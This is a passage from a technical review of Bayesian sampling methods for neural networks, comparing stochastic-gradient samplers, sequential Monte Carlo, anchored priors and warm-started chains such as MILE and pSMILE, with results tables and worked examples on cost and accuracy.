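| Deep ensemble | 89.95% | −0.303 | 76.88% | −0.986 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 91.40% | −0.258 | 76.38% | −0.782 |
| SGHMC | 91.04% | −0.291 | 75.78% | −0.784 |
| SMILE | 91.01% | −0.276 | not reported | not reported |
| pSMILE | 91.35% | −0.260 | 77.32% | −0.771 |

Every sampler had a better log-likelihood than the deep ensemble on both tasks. pSMILE and cyclical SGLD were practically tied on the ResNet, and pSMILE was ahead on the transformer, where it was the only sampler to beat the ensemble's accuracy. However, the samplers started from trained networks, and on the ResNet each chain then ran for 15,000 steps on batches of 512 images, about 150 epochs. All methods therefore had the same number of starting networks but used different amounts of computation.

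pSMILE's practical advantage may be that it is easier to tune. On a small language model with 10.8 million weights, trained on Shakespeare in modern English, it improved on its starting networks for every initial step size from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-3}$. SGHMC performed far worse when the step size was poorly chosen.

### Sampling one layer of a language model

*Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library, posteriors, in which training and sampling differ only in the temperature setting. At temperature zero the injected noise disappears and SGHMC becomes gradient descent with momentum. Several such runs from different seeds form a deep ensemble. Adding the noise back gives a noisy ensemble like that of Wild and colleagues, which converges to the posterior if the step sizes decay and each run is long enough.

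They first repeated the cold-posterior test on a film-review classifier with 2.7 million weights. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation predicted much better at temperatures below 1, but SGHMC improved only very slightly. This agrees with the long HMC runs and suggests that SGHMC's bias is less harmful than that of a Gaussian approximation.

One experiment used SGHMC to sample only the last attention layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, keeping all other weights fixed. It ran ten parallel chains over the layer's 218 million weights while fine-tuning on science textbooks. The test used 100 scientific statements in English with the last word missing, and the same statements in Samoan, which the fine-tuning data did not contain. The score measured how well the model's uncertainty separated the two languages.

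| Model | Uncertainty measure | AUROC | Loss on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, not fine-tuned | Total entropy | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| One fine-tuned network | Total entropy | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Ten SGHMC chains | Total entropy | 0.90 | 4.4 |
| Ten SGHMC chains | Epistemic entropy | 0.95 | 4.4 |

Epistemic entropy, which a single network cannot provide, gave the clearest separation, but the ensemble had a slightly higher loss on English. Samples from one long chain did not improve epistemic uncertainty, probably because the chain stayed in one mode.

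The language-model experiment had no plain ensemble of ten networks for comparison, so we can't tell whether the injected noise mattered. Duffield and colleagues say that the noise term is very small when there is a lot of data. Because the other layers were frozen, even exact sampling would give only the posterior of one layer with the rest held at their trained values, which leaves out uncertainty about the frozen weights.

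### Which samplers keep the guarantee

| Method | With unlimited computation |
|---|---|
| SGLD or SGHMC, decaying steps | Converges to the posterior, slowly |
| SGLD or SGHMC, fixed step | Bias proportional to the step size |
| Cyclical SGLD | Outside the decaying-step guarantee |
| Exact minibatch tests, such as TunaMH | Converges to the posterior, but needs limits on each example's loss |
| Approximate minibatch tests | Bias of unknown size |
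| SMS-UBU | Bias proportional to the squared step size, around a narrowed posterior |
| SMILE and pSMILE | Bias from uneven gradient noise, smaller with rescaling |

In their cold-posterior paper, Wenzel and colleagues concluded that stochastic-gradient samplers are accurate enough for deep networks. The later comparison with HMC on CIFAR-10 partly supports this, since the best sampler was not much further from the HMC reference than the HMC chains were from one another. Sommer and colleagues are more cautious and describe some remaining bias as a constraint that all stochastic-gradient samplers share.

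The bias from a fixed step size, unlike that of a variational family, can be detected by changing the step size. In the normal example, a step of 0.01 gives a variance of 1.253 and a step of 0.005 gives 1.126. Because the bias is nearly proportional to the step, doubling the second figure and subtracting the first gives almost exactly the true value of 1. The second run needs twice as many steps, and both runs need enough samples to distinguish the difference from Monte Carlo error. For a network, the check also works only if both runs explore the same modes.

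## Parallel chains, warm starts and sequential Monte Carlo

Minibatches reduce the computation in each sampler step but add bias. The alternative is to keep gradients over the full dataset and use more processors. The HMC reference run already split every gradient across 512 chips, and each chain still took about twelve days. The remaining option is to run many chains at once, but the gain from that has a limit.

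### The wait that more processors cannot shorten

A chain must take its steps in sequence, because each step starts where the last one ended. Running a thousand chains in parallel produces a thousand times as many samples in the same time, but each chain needs its own burn-in, because averaging over chains does not remove the bias from their starting points.

The burn-in has to grow with the logarithm of the number of chains, or the bias will exceed the random error, which shrinks as chains are added. In the Langevin example that started at 10, bringing the bias down to the size of the random error takes about 20 steps per chain for 100 chains, 31 for 10,000 and 41 for a million.

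Liang and colleagues call the minimum length of a useful run the **irreducible time**, and estimate that it is more than ten times the time of a MAP fit. For a small network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, they measured it at between 1,000 and 10,000 epochs. One HMC chain of 940,000 epochs was 85.4% accurate. Splitting the same work among 32 parallel chains of 29,000 epochs each gave 85.2%. With trajectories a twentieth as long, a single chain of 30,000 epochs was 84.9% accurate, but 32 chains of 945 epochs reached only 83.2%. The total computation was the same, but each of the 32 chains was too short.

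### Sequential Monte Carlo, step by step

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) builds parallel work into the algorithm. It starts with weight settings drawn from the prior, which is easy to sample, and gradually turns on the likelihood. The intermediate distributions are

$$\pi_j(\theta) \propto p(\mathcal{D}|\theta)^{\lambda_j}\,p(\theta), \qquad 0 = \lambda_0 < \lambda_1 < \dots < \lambda_J = 1,$$

so $\pi_0$ is the prior and $\pi_J$ is the posterior. The version that Liang and colleagues use works as follows:

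1. **Start.** Draw $N$ weight settings, called particles, from the prior, and set a running number $Z$ to 1.
2. **Temper.** Choose the next exponent $\lambda_j$.
3. **Reweight.** Give particle $i$ the weight $p(\mathcal{D}|\theta_i)^{\lambda_j - \lambda_{j-1}}$, and multiply $Z$ by the average of these weights. Then divide the weights by their sum, which gives $w_1, \dots, w_N$.
4. **Resample.** Draw $N$ particles with replacement, using the $w_i$ as probabilities. Good particles multiply and poor ones disappear.
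5. **Mutate.** Move each particle with several MCMC steps, such as HMC iterations, whose stationary distribution is $\pi_j$.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the exponent reaches 1. The final value of $Z$ estimates $p(\mathcal{D})$, the constant that MCMC never computes.

The algorithm raises the tempering exponent until the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, falls to $N/2$. For example, four particles with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1.9, so they are worth about two equally weighted ones. If the log-likelihoods of the particles are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the effective sample size reaches $N/2$ after the exponent increases by about $0.83/\sigma$. A standard deviation of 1,000 therefore allows an increase of less than 0.001.

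The mutation (MCMC) steps take nearly all the computation. Resampling leaves several copies of the same network, which count as separate samples only after these steps have moved them apart. Liang and colleagues found that the total number of epochs needed over all stages was roughly the autocorrelation time of an ordinary MCMC chain, so SMC has about the same irreducible time as MCMC.

SMC parallelizes well because its particles mutate independently. On the digit problem, using 32 processor cores to speed up the gradients of a single HMC chain made it only 7.8 times faster. Giving each of 32 SMC particles its own core made SMC 32 times faster. It finished in 30 minutes, compared with three hours for the HMC chain, with nearly the same accuracy.

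SMC can also divide its particles between modes in the right proportions. Liang and colleagues tested this on a mixture of two Gaussians holding 20% and 80% of the probability. SMC converged with 16 HMC steps per stage, but none of the HMC runs converged. On a target with a single Gaussian peak, one long HMC chain needed the least total computation.

### Why separate samplers need weights

Resampling requires the particles to exchange information, which is slow between machines. One SMC sampler with 1,024 particles on 32 machines took 326 seconds, while 32 separate samplers with 32 particles each took 99 seconds and were just as accurate. But a plain average of the results from separate samplers is biased.

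Suppose there are only two weight settings, A and B. They have equal prior probability, but A has four times the likelihood of B, so A's posterior probability is 80%. Each sampler draws two particles from the prior, reweights them once and does not mutate them.

| Particles | Chance | Average share of A after resampling | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 1/4 | 1 | 4 |
| A and B | 1/2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
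| B and B | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |

Averaging many samplers equally gives A a share of 65%, and adding more samplers does not correct this. Weighting each sampler by its $Z$ gives the correct share, $(1 + 1)/(1 + 1.25 + 0.25) = 80\%$. The samplers that drew two copies of B fit the data poorly, so their low $Z$ reduces their influence.

With $P$ samplers, the estimate of a posterior average $I$ is therefore

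$$\hat I = \sum_{p=1}^{P}\omega_p\,\hat I_p, \qquad \omega_p = \frac{Z_p}{\sum_q Z_q}.$$

Liang and colleagues prove that a weighted combination of $P$ independent sequential Monte Carlo samplers, each with $N$ particles, has a mean squared error of at most $C/(NP)$, where $C$ is a constant. Adding samplers therefore reduces the error as effectively as adding particles, and the samplers can run without communicating. Parallel MCMC does not weight its chains this way, so its burn-in must grow as chains are added.

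The proof requires the intermediate densities to stay above some positive constant for every weight setting. A Gaussian prior violates this condition because its density falls towards zero far from the centre. The proof also requires the mutation step to make a particle's new position largely independent of its starting position, which is unrealistic when the posterior has separate modes.

The constant $C$ is also unknown, and it can be very large when the particles mutate for too short a time. With short HMC trajectories on the digit problem, increasing the particles from 32 to 128 raised accuracy from 82.1% to 83.0%, still more than two points below the converged result. Weighting the samplers is a further problem for large networks. If two samplers' estimates of $\log p(\mathcal{D})$ differ by 10, one gets 22,000 times the weight of the other, and the weighted average is practically that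 sampler's answer alone.

### Sampling with the budget of a MAP fit

To see what happens below the irreducible time, Liang and colleagues gave every method about as many epochs as a MAP fit in the experiment with 1,200 images of the digits 0 to 7. The unfamiliar inputs were equal numbers of 8s, 9s, digits with added noise, and pure noise. In the table, "anchored" marks samplers with a modified target, which the next part explains. Epochs are counted per chain or per network because these run in parallel.

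| Method | Networks | Epochs | Accuracy | Epistemic entropy, correct | Epistemic entropy, wrong | Epistemic entropy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 1 | 160 | 92.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 176 | 92.4% | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 80 | 178 | 92.5% | 0.011 | 0.060 | 0.133 |
| SMC, full posterior | 10 | 173 | 79.7% | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| HMC, full posterior | 10 | 160 | 78.4% | 0.303 | 0.325 | 0.598 |
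| SMC, anchored | 80 | 178 | 93.3% | 0.059 | 0.273 | 0.378 |
| HMC, anchored | 80 | 160 | 93.1% | 0.070 | 0.299 | 0.531 |
| HMC, long run | – | 20,000 | 93.6% | 0.097 | 0.410 | 0.713 |

The HMC and SMC samplers aimed at the full posterior were about 13 points less accurate than the MAP fit. The HMC chains were still far from the posterior, and their predictions differed so widely across inputs that their epistemic entropy was almost as high on correct answers as on wrong ones. The SMC particles made nearly the same predictions, probably because resampling had made copies that the short mutations did not separate.

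The long run had not converged. Liang and colleagues give its length as 200,000 epochs in their text and 20,000 in their table, but their appendix shows that the tabulated results come from 20,000. In the appendix, accuracy was 94.8% after 200,000 epochs and 95.1% after 1.8 million, and epistemic entropy on the unfamiliar inputs rose to about 0.90 in one of these longer runs. The deep ensemble is therefore even further from the posterior than it appears in the table.

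The averages also hide differences between kinds of unfamiliar input. On the 8s, epistemic entropy was 0.074 for the ensemble and 0.487 for the long HMC run, although their total entropies were close, at 0.98 and 1.12. The ensemble's predictions on the 8s were uncertain, but almost all of that uncertainty was classed as noise in the data. This is wrong, because a few training images of 8s would have resolved it.

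This error made less difference in practice than one might expect. Liang and colleagues trained a small classifier to flag inputs that a method would get wrong or that were unlike its training data, using six summaries of the method's predictions, including total and epistemic entropy. The AUROC was 0.828 for MAP, 0.855 for the ensemble of ten and 0.892 for 80 anchored HMC chains. They trained and tested the classifier on the same four kinds of unfamiliar input, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it would flag other kinds.

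### Anchoring the prior to a trained network

The anchored samplers first compute the MAP estimate and then replace the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, vI)$ with

$$\mathcal{N}(\theta_{\text{MAP}},\; s\,v\,I), \qquad 0 < s < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

As $s$ shrinks to zero, the samples collapse onto the MAP estimate. Setting $s = 1$ restores the original prior, centred at zero, and therefore the full posterior. Liang and colleagues call the scheme scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo, and the anchored results above use $s = 0.1$. The chains mix faster because they start near a good network and the smooth Gaussian prior counts for more relative to the irregular likelihood. Cooling the posterior slows mixing.

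The sampler is still consistent, but for a distribution other than the exact posterior. The MAP estimate already depends on the training data, so multiplying by the likelihood uses the data twice. In the single-weight model, with ten examples, labels averaging 2 and a prior variance of 1, the exact posterior has mean 1.82 and variance 0.091. Anchoring with $s = 0.1$ changes these to 1.91 and 0.050. For a weight that the data don't constrain, the anchored variance is a tenth of the correct value. More sampling does not reduce these errors.

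The value of $s$ therefore largely determines the amount of uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, with a single layer trained on features from a frozen network, raising $s$ from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the anchored HMC chains' epistemic entropy on photographs of unfamiliar classes from 0.26 to 0.60, compared with 0.05 for the deep ensemble. On film reviews, with the wider of two priors, epistemic entropy on unfamiliar text averaged 0.056 for the ensemble and, for ten anchored HMC chains, 0.038 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.071 at $s = 0.35$. Liang and colleagues conclude that ensembles systematically underestimate epistemic uncertainty, but on the film reviews, whether the ensemble's entropy is lower than the chains' depends on $s$.

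They suggest choosing $s$ by cross-validation, which is a reasonable way to get good predictions but does not measure how close the result is to the original posterior.

### Chains that start from trained networks

A warm start, which begins each chain at a trained network, also saves time but leaves the posterior unchanged. The starting point doesn't change a chain's stationary distribution, so in principle a warm start doesn't reduce accuracy. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) introduced MILE, a method based on warm starts.

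MILE first trains several networks from random starts, which gives an ordinary deep ensemble. It then runs microcanonical Langevin dynamics from each network. Its later minibatch versions, SMILE and pSMILE, also use these dynamics, but MILE injects noise and computes gradients over the full dataset. Each chain takes 50,000 steps for warm-up and tuning, because even a good optimum lies outside the typical set, and then 10,000 steps for sampling. Each step computes two gradients, so a chain takes 120,000 epochs.

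MILE has no accept/reject test. Its designers argue that the test would force very short steps in high dimensions, and that a moderately small step makes the discretisation bias negligible compared with the other errors. They tune the step size by tracking the variance of the energy error per weight.

They compared MILE with the No-U-Turn Sampler, also started from trained networks, on six small regression datasets. Two of the larger ones show the pattern:

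| | Deep ensemble | No-U-Turn chains | MILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing, log-likelihood | 0.390 | 0.625 | 0.645 |
| Bike sharing, minutes | 5.7 | 48.3 | 5.4 |
| Protein, log-likelihood | −1.024 | −0.760 | −0.750 |
| Protein, minutes | 12.4 | 152.9 | 19.5 |

The samplers' times are in addition to the time spent training the ensemble. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues put the total for MILE at about twice the ensemble's training time. Across all six datasets, the total ranged from about two to five times the ensemble's training time.

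The benefit was less consistent on larger networks. On clothing images, with a network of 61,706 weights, a single chain had about the same log-likelihood as the whole ensemble (−0.225 against −0.227), and MILE reached −0.216. MILE tied with the ensemble on one film-review network of 68,448 weights.

Later evidence suggests that good ensembles leave little room for improvement. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports tests on 30 tabular classification datasets, with chains started from the members of a deep ensemble. pSMILE improved the ensemble's log-likelihood by 0.07% to 0.42%, depending on network size and dataset. An adaptive version of SGHMC usually made the log-likelihood worse, and an extensive search found no settings that let the chains move without hurting the predictions.

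Warm-up takes five-sixths of MILE's steps, so shortening it is the obvious way to save time. Schlager, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry*, reuse the curvature estimates that optimisers such as AdamW compute during training to judge how far the sampler can safely move each weight. They report that this substantially shortens warm-up, and sometimes removes the need for it, with negligible extra computation.

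Warm starts do not correct the weights of the modes, so chains that never leave their starting modes have the same error as deep ensembles. SMC's weights could correct it, but they rely on particles that start as draws from the prior, and trained networks are not draws from the prior.

### Two meanings of parity

In their 2026 paper *Position*, Emanuel Sommer and David Rügamer argue that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling now takes about as long as the training that produced that starting point. Their main example is a regression problem on aerofoil noise, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. An ensemble needed 35 networks to match the log-likelihood of one chain, and it took longer to run.

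This is compatible with the irreducible time that Liang and colleagues measured, because the two claims concern different quantities. Sommer and Rügamer count minutes and exclude training time. On the bike-sharing data, MILE's 120,000 gradients took about 2.7 milliseconds each, so even this long run finished in minutes. For the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 500 epochs, and the same sampling budget would take as much computation as 240 training runs per chain. Parity on larger networks has so far come from minibatch samplers, which add the bias of noisy gradients.

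The two groups also define success differently. Liang and colleagues want a consistent estimate of the full posterior, and they count a run shorter than the irreducible time as a failure. Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network. They treat sampling as an approximate method and judge it by whether it predicts better than variational inference, the Laplace approximation or an ensemble with similar compute.

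By that test the evidence favours sampling, though by less than they claim. Some of the comparisons they cite are uneven, including the Llama 3 experiment, which lacked a plain ensemble of ten. Their results also don't show that anyone can sample the full posterior of a large network with the compute needed to train it, and the irreducible time rules that out.

Both groups recommend training a network first and then exploring the region around it. Liang and colleagues change the target distribution to keep the chains near the trained network, while Sommer and Rügamer keep the original target and accept that the chains may never leave that region.

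### A thousand networks for every prediction

Each posterior sample is a complete network, and a prediction has to run through all of them, so ten chains of 1,000 samples require 10,000 forward passes per input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predictions from published sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as long as those from a single network, even with the passes spread over ten processor cores. They consider slow prediction the main practical obstacle once sampling is efficient.

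Storage is easier. A ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights takes about 45 megabytes, so 1,000 samples take about 45 gigabytes, which fits easily on disk but exceeds the memory of many graphics cards.

The simplest remedy is thinning, or keeping only every tenth or hundredth sample. MILE does this and loses little, because successive samples resemble each other. Sommer and Rügamer, however, advise storing nearly all samples and compressing them later, except for extremely large networks, because the number of samples needed depends on the question. If a class probability varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.3, 100 independent samples estimate its average with a standard error of about 0.03. But if only 1% of networks in the posterior predict a dangerous outcome, 100 independent samples will include none of them more than a third of the time.

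The two researchers list several ways to reduce the storage or computation that a set of sampled networks requires. A small, weighted subset of the samples can represent the whole set. A sequential test can run a few networks at a time and stop once the answer is clear, which saves the most computation on easy inputs. A generative model trained on the samples could also produce new weight settings on demand, so the full set would not need to be stored. A compressed set has to preserve the disagreement between networks as well as their average prediction, because losing that disagreement would remove the epistemic uncertainty that was much of the reason for sampling.

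Sampling only the last layer takes less computation. Liang and colleagues did this in their anchored CIFAR-10 experiment, where the frozen network computes 2,048 features for each image and the sampled layer has 20,490 weights. The network computes these features only once per image, and applying 1,000 samples of the last layer to them takes about 20 million multiplications, fewer than one pass through the frozen layers. The researchers also suggest this approach for large language models. However, the samples ignore all uncertainty about the frozen weights.
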